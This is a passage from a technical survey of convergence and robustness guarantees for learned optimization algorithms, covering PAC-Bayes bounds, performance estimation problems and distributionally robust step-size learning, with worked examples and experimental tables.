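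probability of convergence ≥ 1 − (share of training runs that violate a condition) − [ D(Q‖P) + ln(1/ε) ] / λ

The second condition rules out runs that stall because their steps shrink too quickly, as in the earlier example of normalized steps on f(x) = ½x². Starting from x = 10, steps of length 1, ½, ¼ and so on each lower the loss by more than the required amount, but the run converges to x = 8, where the gradient is still 8.

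For quadratics with 200 unknowns, the bound guarantees convergence on about 75% of problems. The observed rate was much higher, because many runs converged without satisfying the conditions. For training a neural network with 351 parameters, the guaranteed rate was about 92%. The learned optimizers were also faster than heavy ball on the quadratics and faster than tuned Adam on the neural network.

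These percentages come from finite runs, which Sucker and Ochs acknowledge is the method's main practical weakness. In the quadratic experiment, they checked 500 steps. Over any finite run, some multiple satisfies the second condition, so they only had to check the first. The run that stalls at x = 8 would pass the same test. The theorem is sound, but estimating the probability that its conditions hold requires assuming that runs keep behaving as they did during the steps checked.

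Meeting the conditions on most problems also made training difficult and slow. Requiring every step to lower the loss does not suit training on random batches, where even a good step can raise it.

### Bounds for existing solvers

Sambharya and Stellato applied sample-based bounds to classical methods as well as learned ones. For a classical method, they choose a number of steps and a tolerance, run the method on N sample problems and record the share q that fail. The true failure rate p then satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

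q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ ln(2/δ) / N

A computer finds the largest p that meets this condition. When q is zero, the result is close to the exact calculation for an optimizer with no failures. Repeating this for many tolerances and step counts shows how many steps are enough for, say, 90% of problems.

They tested two widely used solvers, OSQP and SCS, on three families of problems: sharpening blurred images of handwritten letters, using robust Kalman filtering to track a vehicle from noisy position data with outliers, and steering a simulated quadcopter along a path. In the quadcopter problems, each run started from the solution to the most similar of 1,000 stored problems. The table gives the number of steps needed to bring the residual below 0.001 on 90% of problems.

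| Problem | Worst-case estimate | Observed | Bound from 100 samples | Bound from 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image deblurring | 95,975 | 2,166 | 3,274 | 2,816 |
| Kalman filtering | 6.4 billion | 228 | 243 | 238 |
| Quadcopter control | 8.3 billion | 2,779 | 19,484 | 4,151 |

With 1,000 samples, the bounds are between 4% and 49% above the observed numbers. When the guarantee must cover 99% of problems, the Kalman bound is still close to the observed number (247 steps against 233), but the quadcopter bound is about three times as high (19,364 against 6,370). The worst-case figures make the advantage look somewhat larger than it is, because they come from general convergence rates that Sambharya and Stellato note a sharper analysis might improve.

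Each failure-rate bound holds with probability at least 0.9999. At this confidence, a solver that succeeds on all of ten sample problems is guaranteed to succeed on only 37% of problems. With no failures, the guarantee rises to about 91% for 100 samples and 99.0% for 1,000. Guaranteeing success on 99.9% of problems would take about 10,000 samples, even if the solver never failed.

The method can also use an error measure suited to the application instead of the residual. For Kalman filtering, with high probability, 30 steps are enough to bring every estimated position and velocity within the chosen distance of its optimal value on 86% of problems.

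### Bounds for LISTA and other learned methods

For learned optimizers, Sambharya and Stellato use normal distributions as prior and posterior, and replace the right-hand side of the inequality with

[ D(Q‖P) + ln(N/δ) ] / N

They trained each optimizer on 50,000 problems to minimize the resulting bound. With that many problems, no failures and δ = 0.0001, a divergence of 1,000 guarantees a failure rate of at most about 2%, while a divergence of 50,000 guarantees at most 63%. In early attempts, training often reduced the divergence by pulling the parameters toward zero, which produced poor optimizers, so they added a term that keeps the penalty near a target value.

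One test applied ten-layer versions of LISTA and three of its variants to sparse recovery problems with 512 unknowns. The table shows the squared error relative to the signal, in decibels, so a drop of 10 decibels means a tenfold reduction. The ISTA and FISTA rows give only observed values.

| Method | Trained parameters | Median: observed | Median: bound | 90% of problems: observed | 90% of problems: bound |
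|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISTA | 0 | −0.39 | | −0.09 | |
| FISTA | 0 | −1.78 | | −1.61 | |
| LISTA | 3,932,170 | −1.98 | −1 | −1.31 | 0 |
| TiLISTA | 131,092 | −36.08 | −34 | −30.28 | −28 |
| ALISTA | 20 | −33.50 | −31 | −29.52 | −25 |
| GLISTA | 50 | −43.62 | −42 | −40.97 | −39 |

For the last three designs, the bounds are within 5 decibels of the observed errors and far better than FISTA's results. FISTA does worse partly because, again, it is not designed to recover the signal.

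LISTA had a poor bound and also performed poorly in practice, although ordinary training makes it far more accurate. The researchers attribute the poor results to LISTA's millions of parameters, which make the penalty large and hard to minimize. But TiLISTA has over 6,000 times as many parameters as ALISTA and a slightly better bound. TiLISTA's prior was centered on the matrix that ALISTA computes without training, so the posterior probably did not need to move far. A good prior can therefore matter more than a small number of parameters.

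In another test, a small network learned to predict a starting point for gradient descent on quadratics with 20 unknowns. To bring the residual below 0.001 on 90% of problems, gradient descent needed 533 steps from zero and 184 from the learned starting point, for which the upper bound was 249. In a third test, a neural network learned starting weights from which it could fit a new sine curve from five points. The upper bound on the failure rate never fell below 5%, so the method could not guarantee success on 95% of the tasks at any tolerance.

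### The guarantee covers a random choice of parameters

A PAC-Bayes bound limits the average performance of settings drawn from Q, but most users want to run one fixed setting. If the average failure rate is at most 2%, up to a fifth of the settings could still fail more than 10% of the time. Drawing a new setting for every problem would make the guarantee apply as stated, but the optimizer would behave less predictably. The plots by Sucker and colleagues show the performance of the most probable setting next to a bound on the average over Q.

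A user who has fixed one setting can also test it on new problems and apply the simple bound from the start of this section. This requires no prior, and setting aside 1,000 of 50,000 sample problems for the test removes only 2% of the training data. PAC-Bayes bounds are more useful when samples are scarce, because the user can train and certify the optimizer on the same problems, or when the bound itself is the training objective.

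### Very small errors and rare large ones

PAC-Bayes bounds often need a loss with a known upper limit, because a few diverging runs could otherwise make the average arbitrarily large. On a loss that runs from 0 to 1, however, errors of 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁸ are almost indistinguishable, and a statistical penalty of 0.05 is much larger than either. Counting the runs whose error exceeds a small tolerance avoids this problem, but ignores how far each run is from the tolerance.

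Sucker and colleagues count only runs that end below a threshold, which makes the penalty proportional to the threshold. The average over those runs is below the threshold by definition, so much of the useful information is in the probability that a run ends below it.

*Deep FlexQP* (Oshin, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) uses a logarithmic loss instead. Its optimizer solves problems with a quadratic objective and linear constraints, and small LSTMs set the optimizer's parameters during the run. The paper reports that the logarithmic loss captures performance better when residuals are very small and gives much tighter PAC-Bayes guarantees. For illustration, suppose a scale from 0 to 1 covers residuals from 10⁻¹⁰ to 1, with each power of ten taking up 0.1. A residual of 10⁻³ then scores 0.7, one of 10⁻⁸ scores 0.2, and a penalty of 0.05 amounts to half a power of ten.

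The logarithm also makes rare failures less visible. If 99% of runs end with a residual of 10⁻¹⁰ and 1% end with a residual of 1, the average logarithm corresponds to a residual of 10⁻⁹·⁹, but the average residual is about 0.01. A user who cares about the worst 1% would also need a bound on the failure rate.

### Limited steps and related samples

A bound computed for 100 steps does not cover later steps. Testers can repeat the calculation for longer runs, but no finite sample can bring the bound on the failure rate down to zero. For classical solvers, Sambharya and Stellato therefore use the better of the sample-based bound and the worst-case bound, because the worst-case bound guarantees success on every problem after enough steps. They do the same for learned starting points by limiting how far from a solution the network can place the start. This works because the steps still come from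 a convergent algorithm. A freely learned update rule has no such worst-case bound to fall back on.

Ochs and Sucker extend PAC-Bayes bounds from the final loss to any of their other measures of a run, provided the measure has a known upper limit. For example, the number of steps to a solution has such a limit if the run has a maximum length.

All these bounds also assume that the sample problems are independent. Each problem a controller solves resembles the last, so 1,000 of them may contain much less information than 1,000 independent problems. If they come from 20 flights, and all 50 problems from the same flight succeed or fail together, the sample is effectively 20 observations. With no failures, the 95% bound on the failure rate is then about 14% instead of 0.3%.

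In the quadcopter test, Sambharya and Stellato simulated many flights, pooled the resulting problems and drew from the pool at random. The draws are independent, but the guarantee covers problems drawn from that pool, not a complete new flight. Sambharya and Stellato list dropping the independence assumption as an open problem for classical methods and scaling to larger problems as an open problem for learned methods.

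## Guarantees that hold under a limited change of problems

PAC-Bayes and other sample-based bounds cover only the distribution the samples came from, while worst-case bounds cover problems that may never occur in practice. In *Learning Distributionally Robust First-Order Methods for Convex Optimization*, Ranjan, Park and Stellato seek a compromise by training step sizes to work well on the sample problems and on every distribution close enough to them. Their method relies on computing an algorithm's worst case exactly.

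### Computing an exact worst case

*Empirical and computer-aided robustness analysis of long-step and accelerated methods* (2025) explains that finding an algorithm's worst case is itself an optimization problem. Researchers consider every convex function whose gradient changes at a rate of at most L, and every starting point within a distance R of a solution x*, and look for the pair that leaves the largest gap f(x(K)) − f(x*) after K steps. They call this the performance estimation problem (PEP).

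A computer cannot search over all functions directly. But the algorithm uses only the values and gradients at the points it visits, so it is enough to search over those numbers, provided that some function in the class really has them. Such a function exists exactly when every pair of points i and j, including the solution, satisfies

f(i) ≥ f(j) + g(j)ᵀ(x(i) − x(j)) + ‖g(i) − g(j)‖² / (2L)

where f(i) and g(i) are the value and gradient at x(i).

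These conditions multiply unknown vectors together, which makes the search nonconvex. Treating the inner products as the unknowns avoids this when each step subtracts fixed multiples of the gradients seen so far. Every point is then a combination of the starting error x(0) − x* and those gradients, so the conditions are linear in the inner products of K + 2 vectors and in K + 1 function gaps. The inner products form a Gram matrix, which must be positive semidefinite, meaning that real vectors with these inner products exist. Maximizing a linear quantity under these constraints is a semidefinite program, a convex problem that standard solvers can handle.

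Drori and Teboulle first used this approach to compute upper bounds. *Exact Worst-case Performance of First-order Methods for Composite Convex Optimization* (2015) describes these bounds as exact in surprisingly many cases. Taylor, Hendrickx and Glineur proved in *Smooth Strongly Convex Interpolation and Exact Worst-case Performance of First-order Methods* (2015) that the semidefinite program gives the exact worst case if the problem has at least K + 2 unknowns. With fewer unknowns, it still gives an upper bound, according to *Implicit Primal-Dual Guarantees in Unconstrained First-Order Minimization* (2026).

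For example, for one gradient step of size 1 with L = 1 and R = 1, the textbook bound for gradient descent, LR²/(2K), is 0.5, but the exact worst case is 1/6. One function that reaches it equals ½x² up to a distance of 1/3 from zero and has a constant slope of 1/3 beyond that. From x = 1, the step leads to x = 2/3, where the function value is 1/6. The same calculation can also guide design. Here, a step size of 1.5 gives the smallest worst case, 1/8.

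### Training against nearby distributions

Now suppose that every sample problem is f(x) = ¼x², which has curvature 0.5, and that every run starts at x = 1. Ordinary learning gives a step size of 2, which solves these problems exactly. But on a problem with curvature 1, that step size moves x from 1 to −1 and makes no progress.

| Step size | Gap on the sample problems | Gap at curvature 1 | Worst case |
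|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (ordinary learning) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 (worst-case design) | 0.016 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

If 1% of the problems change to curvature 1, the step of 2 still has the lower average gap, 0.005 against 0.017. If 10% change, the step of 1.5 has the lower gap, 0.027 against 0.05. The best step therefore depends on how large a change the user wants to prepare for.

Ranjan and colleagues measure the change by the Wasserstein distance. It is the smallest average distance over which one has to move probability to turn one distribution into another. Moving 10% of the probability over a distance of 2.5 gives a Wasserstein distance of 0.25. If θ stands for the step sizes and other trained numbers, P̂ for the distribution that gives equal weight to each sample problem, and ε for the chosen radius, their method, distributionally robust learning to optimize (DR-L2O), solves

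minimize over θ: the largest average loss under any distribution Q with W(Q, P̂) ≤ ε

A radius of zero gives ordinary learning, and a radius large enough for Q to put all its weight on the worst problem gives worst-case design.

The method represents each run of the algorithm as a list of inner products and function gaps, and measures the distance between these lists rather than between the problems. In the example, the runs at curvatures 0.5 and 1 are about 2.5 apart with a step size of 2, but only about 1.6 apart with a step size of 1.5. The same radius therefore allows different changes in the problems depending on the step size, which makes the radius hard to interpret.

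*Data-Driven Analysis of First-Order Methods via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Park, Ranjan and Stellato, 2025) had already used this approach to evaluate algorithms with fixed step sizes. Its analysis of random quadratics also explains why a small sample can be misleading. After K steps of gradient descent, problems with a curvature near L/(2K + 1) contribute most to the average loss, and a small sample may contain none of them. As K grows with the number of unknowns fixed, practically all the average loss comes from the worst 1% of problems. Even so, if curvatures near zero are neither especially rare nor especially common, the average loss shrinks like 1/K², faster than the 1/K rate for the worst case.

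### The two theorems

The theorems of Ranjan and colleagues make the following assumptions:

- The N sample problems are independent draws from a distribution P.
- Each step subtracts a combination of the gradients seen so far, with scalar coefficients that training sets in advance within fixed limits.
- Every problem is convex, with the same bound L on the rate at which the gradient changes, and every run starts within a fixed distance of a solution.
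- The number of steps K is fixed, and each problem has enough unknowns for the worst-case calculation to be exact.

They also cover composite problems such as the Lasso, which add a nonsmooth convex term that the algorithm handles exactly, as ISTA does. For these problems, the step sizes for the nonsmooth term must stay above a positive minimum, and the gradient of the smooth part at the solution must be bounded.

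The first theorem states that there is a radius ε̄ for which the following holds with probability at least 1 − β, for all permitted θ at once:

average loss under P ≤ largest average loss under any Q with W(Q, P̂) ≤ ε̄

For large N, and up to a constant factor, this radius is at most

( [ ln(1/β) + p ln(1 + 2ND) ] / N )^(1/q) + 2M/N

Here p is the number of trained coefficients, D is the diameter of the set they may come from, and M measures how strongly they affect a run. The exponent depends on q, the number of distinct entries in the list that describes a run.

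The second theorem concerns the coefficients that minimize the DR-L2O objective at this radius. With the same probability, their average loss under P satisfies two bounds:

average loss ≤ lowest average loss on the samples + ε̄ · Lip(ℓ)

average loss ≤ lowest achievable worst-case loss

Lip(ℓ) limits how quickly the loss can change with the list, and equals 1 if the loss is the final function gap. The second bound alone is no reason to use DR-L2O, because worst-case design satisfies it without any samples. The first bound can be better, but only if ε̄ is small.

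Training is nonconvex, so it may reach only a local minimum. The first theorem still applies in that case because it holds for every θ, but both bounds in the second theorem increase by the difference between the objective value that training reached and the global minimum.

### How many samples the certificate needs

The list for a smooth problem has q = (K + 2)(K + 3)/2 + K + 1 entries. Ignoring logarithms, the main term in the radius shrinks like N^(−1/q), so halving it takes 2^q times as many samples. The last column of the table compares N^(−1/q) at 1,000 samples with its value at one sample.

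| Steps K | q | Increase in samples needed to halve the term | Share left at 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 256 times | 42% |
| 5 | 34 | 17 billion times | 82% |
| 15 | 169 | 7 × 10⁵⁰ times | 96% |

For 15 steps on the Lasso, q is 593, so with realistic sample sizes the certified radius may be so large that the ball includes every distribution. The certificate then reduces to the PEP worst case. Ranjan and colleagues acknowledge that the rate is conservative. Real runs may vary in only a few directions, and sharper results exist for such distributions, but nobody has proved one that holds for all θ at once.

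In the experiments, the researchers instead chose the radius by cross-validation. They trained schedules with radii of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 5 and 10, and kept the one with the lowest average loss on separate problems from the training distribution. This procedure selects for performance on the training distribution, so any robustness to other distributions is a by-product. The theorem's 95% or 99% confidence also no longer applies, because the true distribution may lie outside the chosen radius.

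The computed bound still holds for every distribution within the chosen radius of the samples, although nobody can check whether the true distribution is among them. Because the first theorem covers every θ, a user can also evaluate the finished schedule at the larger, certified radius, if its constants are known. PEP gives a worst-case bound for the finished schedule without any samples.

*Learning Acceleration Algorithms for Fast Parametric Convex Optimization with Certified Robustness* relies on this last kind of guarantee. It trains step sizes and momentum coefficients on sample problems, with a training objective changed to favor a good PEP bound. The guarantee does not depend on the number of samples, and in most of the paper's examples it covers every possible value of the parameters that vary between problems.

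### Logistic regression

In the first experiment, DR-L2O learned the step sizes and momentum coefficients of Nesterov's method for logistic regression. Each problem used 300 randomly chosen rows of a credit-scoring dataset and had 25 unknowns. The experiment used 1,000 training problems and 250 test problems from each distribution. For the out-of-distribution test, the researchers multiplied all the features by 1.25. The table shows results after 15 steps. A problem counts as solved if the final gap is at most 0.001 × (1 + |f*|), where f* is the lowest possible loss.

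| Schedule | Median gap, in-distribution | Median gap, out-of-distribution | Solved, in-distribution | Solved, out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | **0.00003** | 0.01830 | **100%** | 8% |
| DR-L2O | 0.00017 | **0.00004** | 97% | **100%** |
| Worst-case design | 0.00054 | 0.00011 | 83% | 98% |

DR-L2O was somewhat less accurate than ordinary learning on in-distribution problems, but it did not fail on the changed problems as ordinary learning did. It also did better than backtracking line search, a hand-designed method that tries a long step and halves it until the loss falls enough. With the same number of matrix multiplications, backtracking's average gap after 13 steps was more than four times as large as DR-L2O's on both sets of problems.

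The certificate does not cover this out-of-distribution test. Training assumed L = 0.80, but the changed problems had L between 0.91 and 1.20, so they lie outside the class at any radius.

The test is also narrow, because it amounts to running each schedule on the original problems with steps 56% longer. Multiplying the features by 1.25 turns f(x) into f(1.25x), and a gradient step of size α on the new function has the same effect as a step of size 1.5625α on the old one. DR-L2O and worst-case design had kept their steps short enough to benefit from the increase, so both did better on the changed problems than on the original ones. The result shows that DR-L2O leaves a useful safety margin in its step sizes, but it gives little evidence about how the method handles other kinds of change.

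### Lasso and linear programming

For the Lasso, DR-L2O learned only the step sizes of ISTA. The problems had 250 measurements, 500 unknowns and λ = 0.4, and all used the same measurement matrix. The out-of-distribution problems raised the standard deviation of the non-zero signal entries from 2 to 3. The table shows the gap after 12 steps. The final row shows backtracking limited to the number of matrix multiplications that the learned schedules use in 12 steps.

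| Method | Mean, in-distribution | Mean, out-of-distribution | Median, out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | 0.202 | 121,000 | 1.83 |
| ALISTA | 1.56 | 5.71 | 5.54 |
| DR-L2O | 0.206 | 1.54 | 1.42 |
| Worst-case design | 2.26 | 7.38 | 7.21 |
| Backtracking, 12 steps | **0.065** | **0.99** | **0.81** |
| Backtracking, equal multiplications | 0.370 | 3.70 | 3.80 |

Ordinary learning had a reasonable median on the changed problems but an enormous mean, because some of its runs diverged. DR-L2O removed these failures with almost no loss of in-distribution accuracy. ALISTA's weak results are consistent with an earlier finding by Ablin and colleagues that its matrix is unsuitable for minimizing the Lasso objective when λ is large.

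Backtracking was the most accurate method per step. When the methods used the same number of multiplications, DR-L2O was ahead after 12 steps. After 15 steps, the in-distribution averages were close (0.089 for DR-L2O and 0.099 for backtracking), and backtracking had the better median (0.035, versus 0.058 for DR-L2O). Out of distribution, DR-L2O kept a clear lead.

The third experiment filled in missing pixels by solving a linear program with the primal-dual hybrid gradient method, which alternates between updating the unknowns and the constraint multipliers. Training used photographs of faces with 10% of the pixels missing, and the out-of-distribution test used 40 color photographs of other subjects. The next table gives the average Lagrangian duality gap, a measure of distance from optimality, after ten steps.

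| Schedule | Faces | Other photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | 8.25 | 74.9 |
| DR-L2O | **3.03** | **38.6** |
| Worst-case design | 7.10 | 79.6 |

Here DR-L2O did better even in-distribution, where ordinary learning should have the advantage because it minimizes the average training loss directly. This is probably because ordinary learning's ten-step schedule was poorly trained. Its eight-step schedule had a gap of only 3.33 on faces, and a ten-step schedule could come close to that by making two of its steps almost zero. Part of DR-L2O's lead may therefore come from easier training rather than protection against a change of distribution.

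### Comparing runs on familiar and unfamiliar problems

DR-L2O can only train scalar coefficients. Song, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Learning to Optimize with Theoretical Guarantees*, analyzed what happens to a neural-network optimizer outside its task distribution. They compare two runs of the same optimizer, one on a familiar problem and one on an unfamiliar problem. At each step, the network receives different inputs in the two runs. If s is the difference between the inputs and the network's output cannot change too quickly, the mean value theorem gives

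unfamiliar update = familiar update + J s

where J is an unknown matrix of limited size.

The analysis uses the form of update derived by Liu and colleagues, a gradient term plus a bias term. It assumes that on every familiar problem, the trained optimizer behaves exactly like gradient descent with step size 1/L. Song and colleagues then prove that one step on the unfamiliar problem changes the loss by at most

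−‖g′‖²/(2L) + L‖diag(J₁s) g′‖² + L‖(g′ − g)/(2L) − J₂s‖²

g′ and g are the gradients in the unfamiliar and familiar runs, and J₁ and J₂ are the matrices for the two terms of the update. The first part is the progress that gradient descent guarantees. The other two parts grow with the difference between the runs and can outweigh the first, so the theorem does not guarantee that the loss falls. The corresponding bound for a whole run contains a term with no fixed limit or sign, and Song and colleagues conclude that convergence is not guaranteed.

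Even a small difference between problems can cancel the progress that the bound guarantees. In a simplified version with L = 1, 500 unknowns and a gradient term whose network has a sensitivity limit of 1, the second part of the bound alone can do this once the length of s exceeds about 0.03. The theorem also assumes that the optimizer behaves exactly like gradient descent on familiar problems, so it does not apply to one that learned to be faster than gradient descent on them.

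The formula is only an upper bound on the change in loss, and a change of distribution can lower the loss. In the logistic-regression test, two of the three schedules did better on the changed problems. Song and colleagues nevertheless interpret the bound to mean that any change of distribution slows convergence.

The analysis suggested removing the current point from the network's inputs and keeping only gradient information, which makes s smaller. Song and colleagues report that the resulting optimizer converged up to ten times as fast as earlier learned optimizers on unfamiliar problems.

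*L2O-CCG* (2026) applies the same comparison of runs to robust optimization, where a decision must work in every scenario in an uncertainty set. Its learned optimizer searches for the most damaging scenario, and the unfamiliar problems have uncertainty sets with different parameters. These parameters do not affect the smooth part of the objective, so its gradients differ between the two runs only because the runs visit different points. The nonsmooth part, which represents the uncertainty set, adds a separate difference between the runs.

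### Conditions that neural-network training breaks

The DR-L2O theorems do not apply to neural-network training. A network's loss is nonconvex, and its gradient may jump where a ReLU unit switches on or off, so the gradient may have no Lipschitz constant L. Nobody knows how far the starting weights are from a solution, and random batches give noisy gradients.

Most of the optimizers also lack the form DR-L2O requires, in which each update combines gradients using coefficients fixed in advance. Gradient descent with a fixed schedule of step sizes and momentum has this form, but Adam, Lion and Celo2, for example, do not. PEP can also analyze some adaptive rules, such as the exact line search in *On the worst-case complexity of the gradient method with exact line search* (2016), but such a rule leaves no step size for DR-L2O to train.

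The number of steps would be an obstacle, but the number of weights would not, because the size of the semidefinite program depends on the number of steps and sample problems, not on the number of unknowns. For 15 steps of logistic regression, one training update took 7.4 seconds with DR-L2O and 0.009 seconds with ordinary learning. For ten steps of the linear-programming method, a DR-L2O update took 57 seconds, or about eight hours for the 500 updates in a full training run. A run of 10,000 steps, which is short for a large network, would need a Gram matrix with about 50 million distinct entries for every sample problem in the batch.
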